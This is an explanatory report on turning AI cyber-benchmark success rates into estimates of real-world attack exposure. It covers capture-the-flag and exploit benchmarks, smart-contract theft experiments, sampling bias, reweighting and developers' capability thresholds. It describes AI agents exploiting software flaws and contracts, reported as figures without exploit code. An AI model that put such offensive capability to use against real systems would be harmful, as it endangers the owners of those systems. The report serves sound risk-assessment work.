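# From benchmark success rates to estimates of real-world attack exposure

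## What a benchmark score measures and what an exposure estimate needs

Companies that build large AI models, outside laboratories and government institutes test the models on collections of hacking and biology tasks. The result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that a model solves under stated conditions, such as a number of tries or a spending limit. Governments, insurers and network defenders need to know the attack exposure, which is the number or value of real targets that attackers using the model could harm in a stated period. The success rate is one input to that estimate, and often the only one that anyone has measured. The other inputs concern attackers, targets and losses, and analysts estimate them with methods from older fields such as nuclear safety and finance.

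### A test task and its score

Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges, a format from human hacking competitions. The organisers set up a deliberately flawed program or server and hide a short string, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. A participant solves the task by submitting the flag. Cybench, which several large developers use, has forty such tasks from four competitions. They cover six fields, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form).

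Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a typical run. The model works inside an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It reads the task, issues a command, reads the output and picks the next command, until it submits the right flag or runs out of turns. The laboratory ran each task once and allowed three submissions. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models tested, solving ten of the forty tasks (25%). Scores also depend on the test conditions. Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the tasks with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on.

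Those scores date from mid-2025, and such scores quickly go out of date. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

The number of tries needs particular care. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success is

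1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves every task with probability p = 0.2 per attempt, and attempts are independent, its pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) is 67%. But a benchmark score is an average over tasks, and p can vary among them. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@5 is still 20%. A pass@1 of 20% is therefore compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 20% to 67%, and converting one into the other requires the results for each task. Pass@k is the closer guide for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and start again, while pass@1 is closer for one whose first failure raises an alarm.

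Some benchmarks also weight their tasks. PACEbench, which Shanghai AI Lab built to resemble real intrusions more closely, gives a model up to five attempts at each scenario and counts one success as a pass. Nine scenarios with a single flaw count for 30% of the score, three with several computers for 20%, one multi-stage attack for 20%, and two that require bypassing a firewall for 30%. The lab chose these weights to emphasise particular skills, not to match how often attackers meet each situation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 41.7% therefore can't be read as a share of networks or of anything else outside the test.

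### Flaws, exploits and the two catalogues

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Security specialists call an exploit a zero-day when attackers have it before the software's maker knows about the flaw.

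The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures lists known flaws, and each entry, called a CVE, has a year and a number. PACEbench's nine single-flaw scenarios use real entries, such as CVE-2022-32991, an SQL injection flaw that lets an outsider pass commands to a website's database. An entry shows that a flaw exists, not that anyone has exploited it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Neither list records how many computers have each flaw. A model that exploits a CVE in a test scores one solved task whether the flaw is on ten machines or ten million.

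### The four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk from one type of attack into four factors. As an equation:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 10,000 attempts, 200 successes and $100 million in losses a year. A new model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $50 million to the annual losses. A new model that leaves the success rate at 2%, but is so cheap to run that every group makes three times as many attempts, adds $200 million.

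| Factor | What a benchmark contributes | What analysts must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Nothing directly | How many groups are active, and how many newcomers easier tools would attract |
| Attempts per attacker | The running cost of a solved task, if the testers recorded it | Attackers' budgets, staff and other bottlenecks |
| Chance of success | Performance on some of the technical steps | The remaining steps, the defenders' response, how many targets have the flaw |
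| Harm per success | Nothing | Records of past losses, or specialists' judgement |

A benchmark score is only partial evidence even of an attack's chance of success. Unlike a real network, a capture-the-flag task is guaranteed to contain a flaw to find. In PACEbench, models that could exploit a flaw on a lone server often failed once the testers put harmless servers beside it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that testers give the model an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces ambiguity, and that the model may have seen published solutions in its training data. Both problems make a score too high as a guide to real attacks. A score can also be too low because, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World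 Risk*, attackers may build better software around a model than the testers did.

The equation's product is exact only if the chance of success is an average over attempts and the harm is an average over successes. For example, if ninety-nine novices each make 100 attempts, succeed 1% of the time and do $10,000 of damage per success, while one expert makes a single attempt with a 50% chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected harm is about $6 million. Averaging each factor over the hundred attackers before multiplying gives $16 million. Modelling each kind of attack separately largely avoids this error. Murray and colleagues do this, splitting the field by actor, target and method of attack, and their organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, has built nine such models for cyber risk.

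### Naming the quantity

The question "How dangerous is this model?" has no numerical answer until someone specifies whose attacks the estimate covers, on which targets, over what period, in what unit and compared with what. A usable estimate might cover the yearly losses, in dollars, that moderately skilled ransomware gangs cause to American hospitals beyond what the same gangs would cause without AI. Replacing the gangs with a state intelligence service, or the hospitals with home routers, changes every factor in the equation.

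The choice of unit can change which of two attacks ranks as larger. An attack that takes over a million home routers is larger than one that stops a single factory if the unit is machines, but may be smaller if the unit is dollars. It also matters whether the estimate is an average or a probability. An expected loss of $100 million a year may mean roughly that sum every year, or a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, and an insurer would treat the two very differently. Murray and colleagues therefore aim for statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages".

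The comparison is the easiest term to leave vague. Baseline risk is the expected harm when attackers get no useful help from AI. Uplift is the increase over that baseline, either in the harm itself or in one of the factors behind it. Murray and colleagues' baseline is attackers who make little or no use of AI. Developers' baselines vary. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary of its members' rules, Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include rival models, the choice of baseline makes a large difference. A model's uplift over the moving baseline shrinks each time a competitor releases something similar, even though the total harm from AI may be rising, while its uplift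 over a fixed 2021 baseline doesn't change.

### Scores as triggers

Developers mostly do not use such estimates. They specify in advance a capability that would worry them, test for it, and add safeguards if the model has it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of rule a capability threshold and distinguishes it from thresholds on training compute, on the model's contribution to a specified harmful scenario, and on risk itself, expressed as likelihood or severity. Capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyber risk.

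Shanghai AI Lab proposes an unusually concrete threshold. It defines a "safety score" as one minus the success rate and recommends an early warning when a model's safety score on Cybench falls below 0.6, which means the model solves more than 16 of the 40 tasks (40%). For PACEbench, the threshold is 0.5. No model in the 2025 study crossed either threshold. The laboratory calls the thresholds preliminary and bases them on its test results, without calculating what attackers could do with a model that solves 17 tasks but not with one that solves 15. A threshold also keeps its meaning only if the test stays the same. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a second version of PACEbench with 17 new, harder scenarios, so a score of 0.5 on that version would reflect a different level of capability.

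OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to quantifying harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its thresholds, however, are based on what a model can do. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general instruction. High capability requires safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the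 standard. The company also evaluates how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, but that evaluation does not determine the model's capability level.

OpenAI applied the rule in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had also just had a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to both by pausing part of its training for two weeks, isolating its research computers more strictly, and adding monitoring that raised the computing cost of the work it covered by roughly 20%. Some of these measures followed directly from the capability finding. For example, once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical,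 it extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with strengthened protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' rules, says that one company's capability thresholds implicitly serve as its risk tolerance, and gives the company 7% for that part of the assessment. The reviewers want the company to state the maximum risk it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. As Murray and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets such a limit, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

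### Do the scores track risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco go further and argue that capability tests alone cannot show how much risk a model poses. Assessing risk requires identifying a hazard, estimating how often it occurs and estimating its consequences. Benchmark developers choose a hazard and measure part of its frequency. The rest of the frequency depends on whether attackers adopt the technology, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, removes the need for skill or helps them get past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether the technique is new and whether it lets people attack who could not before.

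Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, and ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing and access to language models did not increase it, writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck.

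Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions of the sort an attacker might ask a chat assistant, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the time, and were right on 52%, 55% and 33% of the questions respectively. Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, because such help speeds up known techniques a little without making attacks much cheaper or turning complete novices into attackers.

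Their reasoning is sound and follows the four-factor equation, but their evidence is weaker. Counts of reported phishing can miss attacks that became more convincing without becoming more numerous, and they acknowledge that criminals may just be slow to adopt AI. Their rating of "moderate" is a judgement, not based on a count of attackers or losses, and it applied to the chat assistants of 2024. They warned at the time that more accurate models without safety training, or tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack, would change the rating.

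Defenders of capability thresholds can grant nearly all of this. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a risk threshold measures risk more directly, but prefers capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate future risk reliably, while testing capability is at least feasible. Capability thresholds also have the advantage of timing, because a developer can measure a success rate before releasing a model, whereas figures for losses arrive only after the attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report the strongest argument for broad testing, which is that it serves as an early warning because analysts are bad at predicting which capabilities criminals will take up. They reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to test somehow.

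A benchmark threshold can be crude and still be useful as an alarm, since it only has to separate the models that need more attention from those that don't. But setting the threshold at 40% of Cybench, rather than 20% or 60%, makes sense only given some belief about what attackers could do with models on either side of it, and that belief is an exposure estimate, even if a rough one. The threshold also doesn't determine how much protection is enough. Developers have to decide that once every leading model has passed the threshold, and the decision depends on the size of the harm.

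Nuclear engineers faced the same shortage of past disasters half a century ago. The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated how often serious reactor accidents would occur by breaking them down into sequences of equipment failures and human errors and combining the probabilities of the steps. Official reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but the approach became standard in the industry. Cyberattack analysts have a harder task, partly because they lack records comparable to those for pump and valve failures. Attackers also respond to defenses. Reinforcing one plant does not make equipment fail at another, but attackers who meet a well-defended network can look for a weaker one.

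## Finding out which population the test tasks represent

A success rate is an average over the tasks in one benchmark. Before using it as the chance of success in the risk equation, an analyst needs to know what those tasks resemble outside the benchmark. Survey statisticians face the same problem, and their terms are useful here. The target population is the full set of real systems, flaws or situations that the estimate is about, such as every flaw in the KEV catalogue or every web server in a country's hospitals. The sampling frame is the list from which the researchers drew their tasks, and the sample is the tasks they drew. In a poll about a national election, the population might be everyone who will vote, the frame a telephone directory, and the sample the thousand people the pollster reached.

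Benchmark builders mostly want tasks that are hard, varied and easy for a machine to check. Those aims are sensible for comparing models, but they don't make the tasks representative of any particular population.

One possible error is that the frame leaves out whole groups. Suppose the frame covers a share w of the target population, and the model succeeds at rate s on the covered part and at rate u on the rest. The true success rate is

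w × s + (1 − w) × u

and nobody has measured u. If the frame covers 30% of the population and the model solves 40% of the tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% (u = 0) to 82% (u = 1). Adding more tasks from the same frame does nothing to narrow that range. Reweighting can correct for a group with too few tasks, but not for a group with none.

Selection on the outcome is a subtler error, in which an item gets onto the list because of the result the analyst wants to measure. For example, a list of burgled houses is a poor source for estimating how often burglars get in, because it omits their failed attempts. Finally, even a random sample from a perfect list can be unrepresentative by chance, and this sampling error is likely to be larger when there are fewer tasks.

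### How the main cyber benchmarks drew their tasks

The table compares five widely used benchmarks. "Memory defences" are standard protections that make it harder to use a memory error to take control of a program, for example by loading the program at an unpredictable address.

| Benchmark | Tasks and source list | Main filters | Help the model gets | Memory defences | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
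| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions | Recent as of 2024, professional level, wide range of difficulty | The puzzle's own description and files | Vary by puzzle | Near the maximum (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with flaws in the CVE catalogue | Critical severity, known to be exploitable | None in the version OpenAI runs | Mostly irrelevant to web flaws | 13% in the original 2025 study |
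| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | Memory errors with a known triggering input | Description of the flaw and source code | Not at issue, since a crash is enough | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine | Known or strongly suspected to allow code execution | Description and the patch | On | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Differ by source | Description and an input that triggers the flaw | Off by default | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

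Most descriptions of scope and scoring come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The two September scores are from OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the news site CyberMaterial reported the CyberGym score. The CVE-Bench figure is old, and OpenAI now runs only 34 of the 40 applications, without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. BountyBench, another set of 40 web flaws, instead draws on flaws in 25 systems that companies paid people for reporting. Its frame therefore covers only flaws that someone thought worth reporting and a company thought worth paying for.

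A model's success rate can depend heavily on who found the flaws it is tested on, and how. CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the crashes. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues reuse part of that collection. Their 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from 161 OSS-Fuzz projects and include some that people found by other means, such as reading the code. Their 185 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, come partly from an automated crash-finder and partly from human reports. Models succeeded more often on the human-reported ones. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report flaws that are clearly useful to an attacker, while many machine-found crashes can't be used in an attack. Both groups of flaws are in the same program, so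 a V8 success rate depends on the mix of human and automated finds as well as on the model.

The 193 kernel flaws are a similar mixture. Some come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include a working exploit, and the rest come from syzbot, an automated service that logs kernel crashes whether or not anyone could exploit them. ExploitGym has no tasks on Windows, iOS or Android. If an analyst's target population is office computers or phones, the unknown u in the formula covers most of it.

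Hints also restrict which attack situations the test tasks represent. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the model the patch that repaired the flaw. This matches an attacker who reads a published fix and targets machines whose owners haven't installed it, but not one searching for an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default but supply an input that already triggers the flaw, so the model doesn't have to discover it. Lee and Brumley also warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks, because an attacker still has to turn a laboratory exploit into a reliable, deployable one.

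Defences can change a score more than the choice of model does. With defences off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws (17%), and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. When Wang and colleagues reran each model's successful tasks with standard defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 (5% of the benchmark) and GPT-5.5 on 21. They tried only one set of instructions and one attempt per task, so none of these results is an upper limit on what the models can do. An analyst estimating the success rate against ordinary up-to-date operating systems should start from the results with defences on.

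The success rate also depends on whether the population consists of flaws or systems. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the model uses the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the 898 test environments, but in 90 of them it used a different weakness, often one it noticed while studying the assigned flaw. Its success rate is therefore 13% for a population of flaws and 23% for a population of systems, since a break-in matters to a system's owner regardless of which flaw allowed it.

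### Scores with a ceiling

Some benchmark tasks are impossible. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every ExploitGym flaw, and some of the flaws probably only let an attacker crash the program. In correspondence with Epoch AI, they estimated that 60–70% of the flaws permit code execution when defences are off. If s is a model's raw score and c is the share of tasks that can be solved, the model's success rate on the solvable tasks is s / c. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 42.4% becomes 61% if c is 70%, and 71% if c is 60%.

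Whether to make this correction depends on the target population. The corrected figure is right for an estimate about exploitable flaws. If the population is every memory error that automated tools report, it includes the impossible cases, and the raw 42.4% is closer. Multiplying the corrected rate by a count of all reported flaws would credit the model with exploiting flaws that nobody can exploit. The ceiling with defences on must be lower than 60–70%, perhaps much lower, and there is no published estimate of it.

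Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to identify the right one, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. The true maximum may be lower, because the instructions don't make it clear that the model must use the assigned flaw. If any flaw counts, leading models already crash the programs more than 95% of the time. Epoch AI regards the benchmark as essentially saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

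Time limits also cap scores, but spending more money can remove this cap. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes and was still improving when time ran out. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, at roughly 15 successes. A short limit therefore understates strong models' abilities more than weak models'. OpenAI's later tests on ExploitGym had no six-hour limit, so their 42.4% score is not strictly comparable with the scores from May.

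### A perfect score on old flaws, 39% on new ones

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, and Epoch AI describes them as known or strongly suspected to allow code execution. Flaws that had defeated human exploit writers were therefore unlikely to be included. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra's 100% score reflects its ability on V8 flaws already thought to be exploitable, rather than on V8 flaws in general.

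OpenAI worried that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected such scores, so it built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws from June to August 2026. The model had to run its own code both in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this set. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 78.5% on the original set to 5.5% on the new one. OpenAI attributes part of that drop to a limit of 300 turns and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

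One explanation for the drop is that the model remembered published material. Lee and Brumley guarded against the simplest form of this by rearranging the program's memory between rounds and requiring an exploit to work in every round. In their own runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses and received no credit as a result. But a model could still have learned from public write-ups which technique suits which flaw. The other explanation is how the new flaws were selected. OpenAI chose them by severity and date, not by whether anyone had exploited them, and it acknowledges that some may not permit code execution under the test's conditions. The announcement doesn't include enough information to divide the drop between the two explanations. Whichever is right, 39% is a far better starting point than 100% for a forecast about next month's V8 flaws.

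### Contracts that thieves had already robbed

Smart contracts offer the clearest example of selection on the outcome, because researchers have tested similar agents both on a selected list and on a set closer to contracts in general. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money without human involvement. Its code is often public, and a flaw in it can let an attacker steal the money directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They drew the contracts from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past thefts. Three language models voted on whether an agent could have carried out each theft, and people settled the disagreements. This screening excluded thefts that involved stolen keys or tricked employees.

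The agent receives a contract's source code and a simulated copy of the blockchain from a chosen point, and has an hour to write a script that makes a profit. With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%). Memory of past thefts does not seem to explain much of this, because three of the models together also exploited 19 (56%) of the contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, with exploits worth up to $4.6 million. Cheng and colleagues later ran Mythos Preview on 12 thefts from 2026, and it succeeded on all of them, with exploits worth $35 million.

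Xiao and colleagues then ran two agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on contracts with no known flaw. They started from the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025. They narrowed these in four steps to contracts that implement a standard kind of token (73,542 left), had been traded in September (39,000), had published source code (23,500) and had at least $1,000 available for trading (2,849). Each agent made one attempt per contract. Both found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

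So the success rate was over 50% on one list and 0.07%, or one contract in 1,425, on the other. Most of the gap comes from a factor that the benchmark fixes at one:

yield per contract scanned = share of contracts with an exploitable flaw × chance that the agent exploits the flaw

Thieves have already exploited every contract in SCONE-bench, so all of them have exploitable flaws, whereas almost no live contracts do. If the agents also had about a 50% chance of exploiting a flawed contract in the live scan, roughly four of the 2,849 contracts had a flaw the agents were capable of exploiting.

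The scan alone doesn't show what share of the flawed contracts the agents could exploit. Two finds are what one would expect if they could exploit half of four flawed contracts, but also if they could exploit 5% of forty. Their chance of success may have been lower than on the benchmark, because they had one attempt instead of eight and because contracts with obvious, lucrative flaws may have lost their money before October. The difference matters for forecasting, since a perfect agent would find only twice as much as GPT-5 if GPT-5 was already catching half of what was there, but twenty times as much if it was catching 5%.

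Revenue differs as sharply as the rate. Running the GPT-5 agent on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per find. Average revenue was $1,847 per find, which leaves a profit of $109. On the benchmark, by contrast, two thefts account for 92% of the value of the 19 recent ones, and Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complex its code was. DefiHackLabs records contracts that were worth robbing, unlike the typical live contract.

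Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that such capabilities could enable. They also describe it, more carefully, as what the agents could have stolen if pointed at these contracts. The lower-bound claim has some force, because an attacker who scanned every contract would have reached the vulnerable ones too. But at $1.22 each, scanning all 9.4 million contracts from that half-year on a single blockchain would cost about $11.5 million. The attacker needs cheap filters that discard nearly all contracts but keep the valuable ones, and the benchmark doesn't test that filtering. The live scan shows, however, that crude filters can be enough to break even. One of its two finds was confirmed when a thief took about $1,000 through the same flaw four days later.

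The live scan's rate of one exploitable contract in 1,425 covers only the contracts that passed its filters. The filters removed 99.97% of the 9.4 million contracts, including every contract with unpublished code. The rate may be quite different among those, so applying it to all 9.4 million, which gives 6,600 exploitable contracts, could be far off.

Some test tasks come from sources other than past thefts, but these tasks are also selected. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, uses 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits. It includes only flaws that reviewers noticed, so an analyst still can't use it to estimate how common flaws are. FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, sets objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaw or prepared route, so a task isn't guaranteed to have a known solution. That is an improvement, but Irregular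 still chose the targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite.

### Flaws that nobody managed to rebuild

One way to reduce selection is to attempt every recent entry in the CVE catalogue. Ullah and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system, CVE-GENIE, uses cooperating language-model agents to rebuild the vulnerable software from a catalogue entry and write an exploit that a program can check. It succeeded on 428 of 841 entries from 2024 and 2025, about 51%.

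A benchmark made from those 428 would omit half of its frame, and the omissions would probably not be random. Software that is free, popular and simple to install is easier to rebuild than software that needs a paid licence or particular hardware. If a later model exploited 80% of the 428, its rate over all 841 could be anything from 41% to 90%, depending on how many of the omitted flaws it could exploit. CVE-GENIE also counts an entry as reproduced only once it has a working exploit, so a language model would already have exploited every flaw in such a benchmark.

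Hand-built benchmarks also lose cases during construction, though these losses get less publicity. Wang and colleagues began with 403 V8 flaws that had a triggering input and an identifiable patch, and could validate 185 of them (46%). When a flaw in an ordinary program had no triggering input, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write one and kept the flaw only if it succeeded. That part of ExploitGym therefore contains only flaws that an AI model could already trigger, which probably makes it somewhat easier than the list it came from. They also removed some programs for being too easy, such as script interpreters that let any user run system commands. These decisions are reasonable for a test of exploit writing, but anyone estimating exposure has to add the discarded cases back, or at least count them.

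### Too few tasks

Suppose that a benchmark's forty tasks really were a random sample from the target population, and a model solved twenty. The usual approximate 95% interval for the population's success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of tasks. With p = 0.5 and n = 40, the square root is 0.079 and the interval runs from about 35% to 65%. (Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.) Halving the width takes four times as many tasks. Shanghai AI Lab's warning threshold on Cybench, more than 16 tasks out of 40, sits well inside this noise: a model that solves 17 has an interval of roughly 27% to 58%.

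The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where its width shrinks to zero, so an exact calculation is better there. For 41 successes in 41 tasks, the exact interval is 91% to 100%. For 39% on 20 tasks, a standard small-sample formula gives roughly 20% to 60%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance in which tasks were selected can't explain GPT-6 Astra's drop on the new V8 flaws. The uncertainty is proportionally larger for rare events. Two finds in 2,849 contracts are compatible with a true rate from about one in 12,000 to one in 400. That range puts the GPT-5 agent's cost per find between about $500 and $14,000, so the $109 profit could easily have been a loss.

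Large benchmarks have narrower intervals, but tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the intervals are wider than they would be for the same number of independent tasks. If each project contributes m tasks and the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same project is r, a sample of n tasks is equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent tasks. ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs come from 161 projects, an average of 3.2 per project. If r were 0.3, which is an invented but plausible value, they would be equivalent to about 310 independent tasks.

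Confidence intervals do not account for errors in the sampling frame, which are usually a bigger concern than sampling error in a collection as large as ExploitGym. Treating its 898 flaws as independent gives GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% success rate an interval of only 39% to 46%. But turning on the standard defences removed 71% of Mythos Preview's successes on the same benchmark.

### A checklist for auditing a benchmark's frame

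1. Write the target population down in one sentence, with its unit (flaws, systems, contracts) and its dates. Check that the benchmark counts successes in the same unit.
2. Find the source list and ask what put an item on it. If the entry ticket was a theft, a working exploit or a paid reward, get the share of vulnerable targets from somewhere else.
3. Count how many items survived each filter. Then recalculate the score twice, once as if the model had solved all the discarded items and once as if it had solved none.
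4. List the groups in the population that have no tasks, and estimate what share of the population they make up.
5. Compare the hints with what the attacker in question would have. A patch or a triggering input suits attacks on known flaws, not searches for new ones.
6. Check which defences were on, and use results from the setting that matches the targets.
7. Ask how many tasks have a confirmed solution. Decide whether impossible tasks belong in the population before dividing by any ceiling.
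8. Compare the dates of the flaws with the end of the model's training data, and prefer a score on newer flaws even if there are only a few.
9. Calculate the interval, counting related tasks as fewer than their number, and treat it as the minimum uncertainty.

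## Reweighting the score by target type and severity

An analyst who knows which kinds of flaw a benchmark contains, and which kinds the target population contains, can correct the score for the difference. The method is to sort the tasks into groups, find the model's success rate in each group, and average those rates by population share:

population estimate = Σ (group's share of the target population × success rate in the group)

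where Σ means a sum over all the groups. Pollsters make the same correction, which they call post-stratification, when retired people answer the telephone more often than everyone else.

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has forty tasks and the target population is the known flaws in one hospital group's equipment. Network appliances are devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways.

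| Group | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 30 | 24 | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| Browsers and kernels | 5 | 1 | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Network appliances | 5 | 2 | 40% | 12.5% | 50% |

The raw score is 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. The population estimate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 48%. The raw score is too high because web flaws, on which this model has its highest success rate, make up three-quarters of the tasks but only 30% of the population.

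The formula assumes that success on the tested tasks in a group carries over to the untested flaws in that group. This assumption can be badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% on older V8 flaws to 39% on newer ones. If browsers make up 20% of the population, using one rate instead of the other changes the estimate by 12 points. Narrower groups, such as "browser flaws from the past three months", make the assumption safer but leave fewer tasks in each group.

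### Less bias, more noise

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. The approximate 95% margin for a reweighted score is

1.96 × √( Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n )

where W is a group's population share, p its success rate and n its number of tasks. In the example, the margin grows from about ±15 points for the raw score to ±23 for the reweighted one. The appliance group contributes 87% of the variance, because five tasks are standing in for half the population. Even ±23 is optimistic, since the formula is unreliable for such small groups. An exact 95% interval for two successes in five runs from 5% to 85%.

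Statisticians usually judge this trade-off by mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. The standard errors here are 7.4 points for the raw score and 11.7 for the reweighted one, so reweighting lowers the mean squared error if the raw score's bias is more than about 9 points. The estimated bias is 19.5 points, so reweighting is worthwhile. If the three success rates had been 70%, 65% and 60%, the raw score would have been the better estimate, despite the unrepresentative mix.

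A benchmark builder who knows the population shares in advance can avoid most of this loss of precision. The same forty tasks, divided into 11 web, 7 browser or kernel and 22 appliance tasks, would give a margin of about ±14 points. An analyst using someone else's benchmark can pull the rates of small groups part of the way towards the overall average, as pollsters do in multilevel models. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

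Reweighting can't help if the benchmark has no appliance tasks. A common shortcut is to drop appliances and rescale the other weights to total 100%, which gives 56%. But this assumes that the model does as well on appliances as on a mixture of web applications and browsers, which nobody has tested. The data only show that the true rate is between 28% and 78%.

### Where the population shares come from

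A single organisation can get the shares from an inventory of its software. To estimate them for the flaws that attackers use in general, analysts use lists of exploited vulnerabilities, but these differ in scope. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader KEV list than CISA, which lists a flaw only if a remedy exists and the flaw matters to the US government or critical infrastructure. In 2025 VulnCheck added 884 flaws from 518 vendors, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), while CISA added 245 from 99 vendors.

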